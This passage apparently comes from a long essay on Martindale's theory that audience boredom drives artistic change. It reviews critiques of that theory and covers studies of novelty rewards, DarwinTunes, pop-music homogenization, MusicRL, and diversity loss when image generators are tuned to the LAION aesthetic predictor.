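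Martindale assumed that the existing audience sets the pace of change. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues tested how change happens among writers, using 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. An author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, and the year of publication better explained the rest. Writers did change during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged. This suggests that much of literary change comes from new writers, whose early experiences differ from those of their elders. Martindale grouped his poets by year of birth, so his data can't show whether poetry changed because a generation grew bored or because a new one replaced it.

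The waves in dreamlike content have drawn harsher criticism than the rise in novelty. The statistician Cosma Shalizi attacked Martindale's methods in *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together* (2010). According to *exhausting art* (2010), a blog post about the critique, one of its tests showed that a parabola fits smoothed random noise better than it fits Martindale's data. "Slutsky-Yule" refers to Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule, who showed that smoothing random numbers can create waves. Suppose each point on a graph is the average of three neighbouring random numbers. Two adjacent points then share two of their three numbers, which gives them a correlation of about 0.67. The line will drift up and down in a way that looks meaningful, although the original numbers are independent.

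In a review titled *The Clockwork Muse, by Colin Martindale 1990*, the pseudonymous Bad Horse (2015) admired the book's ambition but not its statistics. He divided the curves for dreamlike content in the four countries' music into runs of rising or falling points. About 25 of the 50 runs were two points long and 19 were three points long. Random numbers would give about 31 and 14. With so few runs, chance could easily account for the difference, so this simple test detects no cycles.

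Bad Horse also objected that Martindale fitted the names of styles to the curves. In the Italian study, dreamlike content should have dipped when mannerism replaced the Renaissance style. It didn't, and Martindale treated the two as a single "Renaissance-Mannerist" style. That may be good art history, but the same data can't then count as evidence that dips mark new styles. Bad Horse also complained that Martindale had chosen scales such as "complex" and "tense" to measure arousal potential, so it was no discovery when the factor analysis grouped them together. This is fair, although choosing the scales did not guarantee that scores on them would rise over four centuries.

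One of the statistical complaints concerns averaging. Bad Horse cites a study in which Martindale found a correlation with time of 0.14 across 150 samples, which rose to 0.66 when he averaged the samples in 15 groups. Averaging hides the scatter inside each group without adding evidence. The poetry result doesn't depend on this step, because Martindale tested the rise among the British poets against differences between individual poets of the same period. The rise could still be a random drift, though such a drift would seldom follow a straight line so closely.

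### Places where art stood still

Shalizi did not dispute that a demand for novelty can wear a style out. He pointed out, in the part of his critique reprinted in *exhausting art*, that the historian Marshall Hodgson had described the same mechanism decades earlier as something already familiar. He objected to turning it into a universal law, and quoted the historian Joseph Levenson on Chinese painting. Levenson wrote that by the middle of the Qing dynasty, the tradition had long since reached the limit of its idiom by any internal standard, yet its painters felt no pressure to be original. Wang Hui was happy to write on a 1692 landscape that it was a copy of a copy of a Song original. Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when its practitioners think it is, and that outside circumstances change their minds.

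Martindale died in 2008, before Shalizi and Bad Horse wrote, but he had already responded to a similar problem raised by Berlyne, that ancient Egyptian art changed extremely slowly. Martindale replied that much Egyptian painting lay sealed in tombs, where nobody could get tired of it. That reply doesn't work for Wang Hui, whose fellow painters knew the older works well enough to copy them.

Martindale also named several conditions under which arousal potential should fall. War or revolution can arouse people so much that they prefer calmer art. Rulers can suppress art they dislike, as the Nazis did, and a small society may not produce enough talented artists to sustain the rise. He also explained why women's fashion had become simpler over several centuries, arguing that plainer clothes reveal more of the wearer, which makes up for the arousal lost from simpler designs. Each condition is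 reasonable, but together they offer so many ways to explain a decline that it's hard to say what pattern in art history would have counted against his theory.

Some of his side predictions are easier to test because they compare art forms within one society, where wars and rulers affect both. If exposure drives change, living-room furniture should change faster than bedroom furniture, and everyday clothes faster than formal dress. Because meaning and novelty both add arousal, painters of nudes should innovate more slowly than painters of still lifes.

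They still assume that audiences want novelty, which is doubtful for at least some audiences. Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reports on a large analysis of fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters. The analysis found that readers consistently chose familiar stories, even though they enjoyed novel ones more. A reward model trained on which stories people open would therefore learn to favour the familiar, while one trained on how much people enjoyed them might not.

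Bad Horse also argues that people often stay loyal for life to the music they heard as teenagers, and asks why, if boredom ended the baroque style, we don't go back to it now that nobody is tired of it. To some extent we do go back to old styles. Martindale himself noted that the baroque came back into favour in the 1920s and mannerism in the 1950s.

### Agents that get bored

Habituation should produce revivals when it fades and the choice of styles is limited. In the earlier example, the plain, painterly and glossy styles had scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If each showing of a style lowers the audience's liking for it by 1.2 points, half of any earlier loss recovers with each new picture, and the generator always makes whatever the audience likes best at that moment, the first six pictures will be glossy, painterly, glossy, plain, glossy and painterly. The audience is bored throughout, but nothing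 escalates, because boredom leads to escalation only if there is always a more extreme style to try.

In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), whose title refers to Martindale's book, Rob Saunders and John Gero simulated a group of novelty-seeking agents. Each agent looks for artworks and assesses how interesting they are, and it loses interest in a kind of work as it sees more of it. An agent that finds a particularly interesting work passes it on to other agents, which can reward the finder. An agent's success therefore depends on what the others have grown used to as well as on its own taste. Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty the agents looked for and studied the effects on the artworks and on how the agents organized themselves.

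Unlike a standard reward model, these agents remember their history, and it changes their judgments. The system therefore models what happens when new ratings are collected from raters who remember. It isn't evidence that people behave this way, because Saunders and Gero designed the agents to seek novelty.

### A network rewarded for fitting no style

In *CAN* (2017), Elgammal, Liu and colleagues described a picture generator inspired by Martindale's theory. They started from a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. When the real pictures are paintings, this training rewards the generator only for imitating existing art.

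Elgammal and colleagues trained the discriminator on 75,753 paintings, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art, labeled with 25 styles. Besides separating real art from generated pictures, it had to identify the style of each real painting. The generator was rewarded when the discriminator classified its picture as art and penalized when the discriminator could identify the picture's style. The researchers based this on Martindale's hypothesis that artists raise arousal potential only slightly at a time, because too large a jump would put people off.

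If $p_k$ is the probability the discriminator gives to style *k* out of *K* styles, the penalty for a recognizable style is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\log p_k + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\log(1-p_k)\right].$$

The penalty is smallest when the discriminator finds every style equally likely. With two styles, it is 1.39 points for an even split, 4.62 for a picture assigned to one style with 99% confidence, and 6.91 at 99.9%. The penalty keeps growing as confidence approaches certainty, so training strongly pushes the generator away from any style its pictures clearly fit.

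The new system produced mostly abstract pictures. Elgammal and colleagues showed them to online workers, mixed with pictures from an ordinary adversarial network, paintings by Abstract Expressionists and works from Art Basel 2016. The workers thought a human artist had made 53% of the new system's pictures, against 35% for the ordinary network, 85% for the Abstract Expressionists and 41% for Art Basel. They liked the new system's pictures slightly more than the ordinary network's, rating them 3.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale.

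That comparison was uneven because the ordinary network made pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and the new one made pictures of 256 by 256. When the researchers repeated it at equal resolution, the gap in liking shrank, with scores of 3.30 against 3.23. The new pictures scored higher for novelty, at 3.27 against 3.08, and also for ambiguity and complexity, but slightly lower for surprise. Workers attributed 75% of them to an artist, compared with 65% for the ordinary network. These differences are small for a system designed to raise arousal potential.

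In another test, 21 workers rated how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring the pictures seemed. The generated pictures scored higher than both sets of human paintings on every question, which surprised the researchers. They wondered whether the workers' taste lagged behind contemporary art. Martindale's theory would predict such a lag, because people who see little new art have had less chance to tire of older art.

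The cleanest test removed only the penalty for recognizable styles. Without it, the generator made hazy portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. Art history students compared pairs of pictures, one from each version, and picked the one made under the penalty as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. Each result is a lead of about 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. So a reward for novelty doesn't have to make pictures less appealing, at least to people who know a lot about art.

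The system nevertheless had nothing like habituation, because its list of styles stayed fixed and never included its own pictures. If it had made the same unclassifiable picture every time, the style penalty would have stayed at its minimum. Elgammal and colleagues rewarded the system only for departing from earlier art, not for varying its own work. They did point out that it could keep learning from new art. If they had retrained the discriminator after each round with the generator's latest work as a 26th style, the generator would have had to keep changing, much as Martindale thought artists do.

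### A novelty bonus in preference tuning

The same distinction applies to novelty rewards in today's tuned generators, because what a reward does depends on what it counts as old. In the three-style model, developers could add a bonus for whatever the generator currently makes rarely. Let the bonus be λ times the negative logarithm of a style's current share. The best tuned share of a style is then proportional to

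$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; e^{r/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

Without a bonus, tuning at β = 0.1 made 99% of the pictures glossy. With λ at 0.4, 64% are glossy, 26% painterly and 10% plain. The raters' preferences still affect the mix, but the other styles no longer nearly disappear.

The bonus rewards rare pictures regardless of why they are rare. Suppose that 1% of the starting generator's pictures are garbled and that raters score them at −1. Ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 would almost eliminate them. The bonus brings them back to roughly one picture in 150 because the generator rarely makes them. Elgammal and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring that a picture pass for art, and a novelty reward for any other generator would need a similar check on quality.

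A rarity bonus also takes no account of what people have already seen, so once the mix reaches 64, 26 and 10, it stays there however long people go on looking at the pictures. To imitate a bored audience, developers would have to compare each new picture with a record of what people have already seen, and update that record after every round. Training would then push the generator to keep changing its pictures even if the raters never changed. Whether it escalated or rotated through old styles would depend on how quickly older pictures faded from the record and on whether the generator could still find something new that people liked.

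## Music selected by listeners

In DarwinTunes, an online experiment at Imperial College London, thousands of people rated short loops of computer-made music, and a program bred new loops from the ones they liked best. Listeners rated every new generation, so the program worked from fresh human ratings. The loops improved quickly and then stopped improving. The researchers found that the way the loops reproduced explained this plateau better than listener boredom did.

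### Breeding loops by popular vote

Robert MacCallum ran the experiment with the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and others. A short piece of computer code served as each loop's genes and produced about eight seconds of sound from sine waves. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that the researchers limited every loop to four bars of four beats in the Western 12-tone scale. It says they avoided real instruments because some people hate accordions, for example, and would mark down a good tune played on one.

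According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, the researchers started with two random loops, nicknamed Adam and Eve, and bred their descendants for 100 generations without human choice to get a varied population of 100. The website then streamed these loops to visitors in random order. In an interview broadcast by KANW (2012), MacCallum said each loop played twice, so listeners had about 15 seconds to choose a score from 1 ("I can't stand it") to 5 ("I love it"). They did not know how anyone else had voted.

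Whenever 20 loops had received ratings, the program paired up the ten most popular and made four offspring from each pair. Each offspring combined code from both parents, with some random mutations. The 20 offspring replaced all 20 rated loops, including their parents, while the other 80 loops stayed in the population. By publication, 6,931 listeners had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and 50,480 loops had existed.

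These ratings alone could not show whether the music had improved. A visitor in generation 2,000 heard only loops from around that time and might have had a different standard for a 4 than a visitor in generation 50. The researchers therefore picked 2,000 loops at random from the whole history and asked people to rate them side by side. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

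Music-analysis software showed the same pattern in two features of the loops, chord clarity and rhythmic complexity. Breeding alone did not cause the rise, since by generation 100 both features were much higher in the loops that listeners had selected than in control populations bred without ratings.

Another experiment suggests that a rise in rhythmic complexity need not be the start of escalation. *μTunes* reports on a population of single-line melodies, also evolved by popular vote, whose overall complexity fell over time even as their rhythms grew more varied. The melodies kept more closely to the notes of one scale and sounded more consonant, so the votes raised one source of arousal potential while lowering others. The researchers also saw early signs that the melodies were splitting into separate genres, which is the opposite of homogenization.

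### Why the loops stopped improving

The loops plateaued without reaching the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the researchers estimated would have the most appeal, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. Listeners still had something better to select for, so something else was preventing further improvement.

To find out what, the researchers used the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

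$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here *z* is a loop's appeal, *w* is its number of offspring relative to the average, and Δ*z* is its offspring's appeal minus its own. The first part measures selection and is positive when more appealing loops have more offspring. The second part measures transmission and is negative when offspring are on average less appealing than their parents.

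Losses in breeding can cancel the gains from selection. Suppose the 20 rated loops average 3.0 for appeal and the ten that breed average 3.4, so selection adds 0.4. If the offspring are on average 0.1 less appealing than their parents, the new batch averages 3.3 and the music has improved. If they are 0.4 less appealing, the average stays at 3.0, even though listeners are choosing just as carefully as before.

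The researchers concluded that something close to the second case had happened. *Data from: Evolution of music by public choice* (2012) attributes the plateau mostly to a decrease in the fidelity of transmission, meaning that offspring had become less like their parents. MacCallum told New Atlas that as the loops grew more complex, random mixing broke up good combinations of melody, bassline and rhythm. An offspring might inherit two basslines and no tune. The early loops had few such combinations to lose. Mutation may also have done more damage to complex loops. MacCallum's team later changed the program to breed similar loops with each other.

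The explanation is convincing for DarwinTunes but may not apply to neural-network generators. Preference tuning makes well-liked outputs more likely without cutting them up and recombining the parts. A good match between tune and bassline can therefore survive, and a plateau in a tuned generator would need another cause.

Human musicians do not vary their material at random either. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber raised this objection in a reply, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012), arguing that people change what they pass on in particular directions because some forms are easier to learn or remember. In earlier experiments by Kirby and others, people learned an artificial language from the previous learner's version of it. The languages gradually acquired basic properties of real ones, though nobody selected the better versions. A neural generator's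 training data also biases what it offers to raters, so their taste may be only part of the reason its outputs become alike.

### Could DarwinTunes have revealed boredom?

Each listener gave about 12 ratings on average, which is about three minutes of music at 15 seconds a loop. Each generation took about 34 ratings, so if listeners had come one at a time, a visit of average length would usually have ended before the next offspring appeared. Some people surely stayed longer or came back, but judging by the averages, most were probably newcomers with no memory of earlier rounds. In the escalation model, newcomers ask for the same level of novelty in every round.

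Even if every listener had stayed, the breeding rule would also have hidden some of their boredom. Listeners gave numerical scores, but the program used them only to separate the top ten loops from the bottom ten. If a listener grew tired of the whole style and took a point off every score, the same ten loops would still have bred.

The side-by-side test offers some evidence against strong escalation, because the late loops were on average as appealing as loops from around generation 600. If a core of regular listeners had pushed the loops toward ever stranger music, people who had heard little of it should have liked the late loops less. This argument is weaker if many people in the test were regulars themselves. A clearer check would be to split the ratings by how many loops each person had already heard and see whether regulars preferred the newer ones.

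The listeners were also an unusual group. They included the researchers' students as well as members of the public, according to the university's press release, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012). Leroi suspected that many were ravers, since the loops had come to sound like electronic dance music. He had played them at small parties and thought them danceable, but said "you don't want to listen to them all night". Listeners who grew tired of the loops could leave the website, and the ratings would then not reflect their boredom.

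The loops also had little room to escalate, because each lasted only eight seconds. Sharon Levy, who taught music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that much of what people value in Western music lies in how composers develop their material over long stretches. The main results concern average appeal, chords and rhythm, so they don't show whether the 100 loops in a generation became more alike.

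### Pop recordings grew louder as their timbres narrowed

Pop listeners hear the same songs for weeks and the same styles for years, so they have far more time to get bored. Musicians have also had several decades of recorded pop in which to respond to that boredom.

*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010, including rock, pop, hip hop, metal and electronic music. For each beat, the data describe the loudness, the pitches and the timbre, the quality that distinguishes a piano from a guitar playing the same note. The researchers sorted these descriptions into types, took samples of a million beats from five-year periods, and counted how often each type occurred.

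The recordings' median loudness rose from −22 to −13 decibels, on a scale where 0 is the highest level a digital recording can hold. That is roughly an eightfold increase in signal power, measured in the recordings themselves, regardless of where listeners set the volume. The difference between loud and quiet beats stayed about the same, with the middle half of them spanning about 9.5 decibels. The median can't keep rising indefinitely with the same spread, because the loudest passages will reach the maximum level long before the median does.

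Timbre became less varied from 1965 onwards, as the most common types took up a growing share of the beats. Listeners may not have noticed, because the common types also changed. Rankings of timbres by how common they were in different years had an average correlation of only 0.57, compared with 0.97 for combinations of pitches. A song could therefore sound new because of a fashionable timbre even as the range of timbres in use shrank.

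Pitch changed less. Common pitch combinations stayed common, but later recordings moved from one combination to the next in fewer ways. Serrà and colleagues suggest that an old song could pass as new if a band slightly simplified the chord changes, replaced the instruments and recorded it louder.

Intensity and sameness can therefore grow together. Loudness is one of Berlyne's psychophysical sources of arousal potential, so its increase looks like escalation, while the narrowing of timbre looks like homogenization. But the recordings don't show that bored listeners caused either trend. Serrà and colleagues mention that record companies competing for attention on the radio could also explain the increase in loudness. A song slightly louder than the one before it may stand out even to someone hearing pop for the first time. If every company reasons this way, recordings will keep getting louder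 without any change in listeners' taste.

### The charts did not steadily narrow

*The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) found no such steady loss of variety among hits. It analysed 30-second segments of 17,094 songs, 86% of those that reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. MacCallum and Leroi worked on both this study and DarwinTunes.

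The researchers described each song as a mixture of 16 topics. Eight were kinds of chord change, such as the dominant sevenths common in jazz and blues, and eight were kinds of timbre, such as "drums, aggressive, percussive". They then grouped the songs into 13 styles and measured the variety of each year's chart in four ways:

- the number of different songs
- the effective number of styles, which is 13 if all the styles are equally common and close to 1 if a single style dominates
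- the effective number of topics, calculated in a similar way
- disparity, the total spread of the songs' musical features around the year's average

The last two changed most, falling to a minimum around 1984 and then rising to their highest levels in the early 2000s. The fall came from timbre, as aggressive drums and loud guitars made up a growing share of the chart, and the recovery came with rap. Mauch and colleagues concluded that the charts showed no progressive homogenization and little sign of regular cycles in diversity.

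The two studies conflict less directly than they may seem to, because they sampled different music and measured different kinds of variety. Serrà and colleagues studied a broad collection of recordings, while Mauch and colleagues studied hits. To see how the measures differ, suppose two songs both alternate between piano and guitar. If one switched to only piano and the other to only guitar, the songs would differ far more from each other, but their combined stock of timbres would stay the same. Disparity would reflect this change, but the beat counts of Serrà and colleagues would not.

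*Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) supports parts of both accounts. Parmer and Ahn compared hits with random samples from the Million Song Dataset, which Serrà and colleagues had also used. They found that popular songs were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than 50 years earlier, but had grown more alike in loudness. Similarity in timbre varied from one era to another. The clearest evidence of homogenization is therefore in loudness, which also increased.

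Parmer and Ahn also found that the complexity of hits clustered more tightly around the average than that of other songs. They took this as support for an inverted U between complexity and pleasure, in which listeners most enjoy music of intermediate complexity. A preference for typical songs would explain the result equally well, because a song of average complexity is also a typical song. Separating the two explanations would require an audience for whom typical music is unusually simple or complex.

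Some of the charts' history resembles the earlier model in which a bored audience rotates through a few styles. Loud, energetic guitars peaked in 1966 and 1985 and were becoming more common again in 2009. Piano and orchestral sounds, prominent in the 1970s, returned in the 2000s. But the pace of change varied. Mauch and colleagues identified three bursts, around 1964, 1983 and 1991, when the charts changed four to six times as fast as in the quieter years that followed.

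The largest burst, in 1991, came with the expansion of rap, which had developed in the South Bronx in the 1970s. Rap had grown for years largely outside the charts, so it was available when the charts had become narrow. Even if people had tired of drum machines and loud guitars by 1984, they could not have turned to rap if nobody had been making it. A single tuned generator has no such outside source of new styles unless its developers add outputs from elsewhere.

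### MusicRL and the choices of 300,000 pairs

Before they had any ratings to work with, developers of music generators tried to discourage monotony within a piece by writing rules. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2017 system whose reward followed rules from a theory of melody, including one against repeating notes too often, and a 2020 system that deducted one point for excessive repetition of a note. A generator could obey such rules and still write nearly the same piece every time.

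MusicRL was the first music generator tuned on human preferences at a large scale. Google DeepMind started from MusicLM, which turns a written description into music, and offered it to the public on a website. Users typed a prompt, got two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers kept only choices by users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

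They trained a reward model on 285,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 15,000. It predicted the user's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Members of the team did no better than the model when they judged 156 of the pairs themselves, also agreeing with the users 60% of the time. Earlier researchers had estimated agreement at 73% to 77% for text summaries.

Strong tuning can reduce variety even when listeners agree only weakly. If 60% of listeners prefer one kind of clip, tuning can fill nearly all the output with it, as it did with the glossy style. The other 40% would almost never hear what they preferred, even though the data recorded their choices accurately. The output would become homogenized because tuning averaged over different tastes, even if no one's taste changed.

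The researchers also tried to find out what users were responding to. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy. An automatic score for how well a clip matched its prompt picked the user's favourite only 51.6% of the time, and a score for sound quality 53.3%. Cutting the clips to 3–5 seconds lowered the reward model's accuracy from 60% to 56%. Users apparently cared about something that takes longer than a few seconds to hear, which the researchers call musicality. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey of the field, takes these results as a sign that the usual automatic measures are inadequate.

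The researchers tuned one version of MusicLM on the scores for prompt matching and sound quality, a second on the users' choices, and a third on the scores and then the choices. Experienced listeners compared clips from each version with clips from the original. Excluding ties, they preferred the first version 83% of the time, the second 74% and the third 87%.

However, the researchers report that training on the users' choices led to over-optimization in fewer than 2,000 steps, whereas the other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimize. After over-optimization set in, the clips could match their prompts much less well. The team avoided this by checking the scores and listening to the music to choose which stage of training to keep, so the win rates are for a version that people selected.

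If clips stopped following their prompts, clips for different prompts might also start to sound alike. The main results include no measure of diversity, so they can't show whether the clips became more alike. They do include the KL divergence from the original generator, but this doesn't measure variety.

The 300,000 choices were fixed ratings of clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one the team tuned. Cideron and colleagues recommend collecting choices on the tuned generator's own output and repeating the process, eventually with a system that learns continuously from its users. If the same people kept using such a system, their habituation could influence it. But each choice would still be between two clips from one generator, so it might not show that a listener was bored with both. The optional trophy would partly help, because withholding it is much like choosing "neither",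 though some people would skip it only because they were in a hurry.

### A piano model tuned on predicted enjoyment

Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) did look at diversity in a smaller experiment, reported in *SMART*. They tuned a piano music generator without collecting any new preference data. As the reward, they used the "content enjoyment" score from Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on people's scores for ten-second pieces of audio. This is one of the model's four scores and runs from 1 to 10.

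The generator writes music as MIDI, a list of notes with their timing and force. In each round of training, it wrote eight continuations for each of eight prompts. A program then played them with a sampled piano sound, and the reward model scored the recordings. The run lasted 200 rounds and took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

The researchers then asked 14 people from a university computer science department to rate excerpts from the original and tuned generators. The tuned generator's excerpts scored about 1.2 points higher out of 10. Its pieces had more notes, fewer pauses and more notes sounding together. They covered a wider range of pitch and force, and were played more softly on average. Most of these changes add activity or complexity, but they can't be escalation because the ratings behind the reward never changed.

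The original generator sometimes wrote very sparse pieces, while the tuned one usually wrote about 70 notes per piece. The tuned generator's pieces were busier, but they varied less in their number of notes.

The reward model has obvious flaws. It gave a live recording by the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson 7.48 for enjoyment and one of John Cage's sonatas for prepared piano 5.96. Ten MIDI pieces from the generator's original training data averaged 5.35 with one piano sound and 6.60 with another, a gap almost as large as the one between Peterson and Cage. The tuned generator often scored higher than the real performances, which Jonason and colleagues regard as a weakness of the reward model rather than a success for the generator. Because the model processes only ten seconds at a time, its scores can't reflect whether a phrase returns a minute later or whether a listener has heard twenty similar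 pieces that day.

The researchers tested stronger tuning by training for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, first with the KL penalty and then without it. Predicted enjoyment rose further, while diversity fell sharply. They showed the loss of diversity by averaging the notes of 1,000 pieces over the first 16 beats. If the pieces differ, the average is a blur, but if many of them play the same notes at the same moments, a pattern stands out. The patterns became more distinct as the tuning got stronger.

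The theory predicts this narrowing for fixed ratings, and nobody's taste could have changed in this case. However, the averages do not measure how much variety the generator lost, and two pieces that share their opening notes can still differ later. The 14 listeners also heard only the generator from the shorter run, so their ratings can't show whether people would have enjoyed the more uniform music less.

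## Image generators tuned to the LAION aesthetic predictor

The piano experiment showed a loss of variety but did not measure how large it was. Researchers have measured this loss in images, often using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. This small model estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like a picture. Its ratings have stayed fixed since it was created in 2022.

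### How the predictor scores a picture

LAION is a non-profit organization that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to create open datasets and models. His predictor doesn't work on the picture itself. It uses the picture's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers from a model that places pictures and texts with similar content close together. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers,

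$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b,$$

where *e*(*x*) is the embedding of picture *x*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training set the weights to match people's answers when asked how much they liked an image.

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, reports that some networks that could fit curves predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the weighted sum because he thought it ranked pictures best. A generator trained on this score is therefore rewarded for adding more of a liked feature, however much is already there, because a given change in the embedding adds the same number of points whether a picture starts at 5 or at 8. The straight line in the saturation example had the same flaw.

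The predictor is mainly used to filter training images and as a reward during tuning. Schuhmann used it to score 2.37 billion web pictures with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on those. Only 625,000, or about one in 3,800, reached 6.5. Filtering can therefore shift a generator somewhat toward images the predictor scores highly, even before any preference tuning.

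### Whose taste the score records

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They compared its scores for 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and the 1.2 billion web pictures that LAION had used it to select. They also used Schuhmann's blog post, code, data files and an unlisted ten-minute video to piece together how he had made the predictor.

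About 60% of the rated images were photographs from an English-language contest website, where members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were early AI pictures that volunteers generated and rated in 2022. The other 6% were logos that 18 volunteers rated. The typical contest photograph had about 200 votes, while the typical image in the other two sets had one.

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings of AI pictures. They averaged roughly 3,000 ratings each, enough for a person to tire of a style. If their taste changed as they rated, training blended their early and late ratings into a single standard.

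The predictor learned only from average scores, which also hid disagreement among voters. A photograph that half the voters rated 9 and half rated 3 has the same score in the training data as one that everybody rated 6. The contest photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

The resulting scores are higher for realistic pictures of familiar subjects. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reached that level, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. This looks more like a preference for typical pictures than for high arousal potential.

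Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher, and most of them were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman collections. But those collections contain many three-dimensional objects, and the predictor seems to favour flat pictures, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of culture from that of medium. Among the web pictures, captions of those scoring above 6.5 mentioned women more often than expected by chance, a bias that the image company Krea has also criticized.

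### Turning the score into a reward

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the predictor as a reward for denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). They first had to solve a problem, because many reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the generator would produce a given output, and this is impractical to calculate exactly for a diffusion model's finished picture.

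Their solution was to treat each denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the generator takes the prompt and a noisy picture and produces a slightly cleaner one. The probability of that single step is easy to calculate because it follows a bell curve around the network's prediction. The reward arrives only when the picture is finished. DDPO then changes the generator's parameters θ in the direction

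$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right],$$

where *c* is the prompt, *x*₀ the finished picture and *x*ₜ the picture with *t* steps to go. If a picture of a cat scores well, training makes every step that led to it more likely, including steps that mostly shaped the background.

DDPO limits how much each update can change the generator, but its basic objective doesn't penalize the total distance from the starting model. This corresponds to β = 0 in the exponential tilting formula, where the optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

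Another 2023 method, DRaFT, uses the predictor's simple form to calculate which small changes to a picture would raise its score, then passes this information back through the denoising steps. This is much faster than generating pictures and reinforcing the ones that score well.

### Measuring what tuning removes

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which too much tuning can damage a generator. Its pictures can stop showing recognizable content that fits the prompt (semantic collapse), or they can become alike (diversity collapse). The researchers check for semantic collapse using other reward models, including ImageReward, which was trained on people's preferences among pictures made from text prompts.

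To measure diversity, they calculate the distance between every pair of pictures and take the average:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

The distance *d* can be either LPIPS or DreamSim. LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the activity at matching positions in several layers, so it responds strongly to texture and layout. DreamSim, which is trained to match people's judgments of overall similarity, turns each picture into a single list of features. Its distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical pictures have a distance of zero on both measures.

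In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the LAION score with 40 simple animal prompts. They evaluated each method on 32 pictures per prompt. An epoch here is one round of generating pictures and training on them. DAV, in the last two rows, is their method.

| Method | LAION score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
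|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| DDPO, 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| DDPO, 300 epochs | 6.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| DDPO, 500 epochs | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| DDPO with KL penalty, 400 epochs | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DRaFT, 42 epochs | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty, 2,000 epochs | 6.78 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
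| DAV, 100 epochs | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty, 100 epochs | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The LPIPS figures are averages over pairs of pictures from all the prompts. With 32 pictures for each of 40 animals, only about 2% of the pairs show the same animal. Even if all the pictures of each animal became identical, the average would fall only from 0.65 to about 0.63. DDPO's drop to 0.48 must therefore come mostly from pictures of different animals becoming more alike, as happens when a generator develops a house style.

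Images generated from the same prompt also become less varied. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared training methods on prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah, again with an aesthetic reward. PPO, the standard algorithm whose limit on updates is also used in DDPO, produced the least varied images for all four prompts.

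When Kang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a larger generator, with DRaFT, the LAION score rose from 5.45 to 7.18. Diversity also fell, from 0.59 to 0.49 on LPIPS and from 0.72 to 0.48 on DreamSim.

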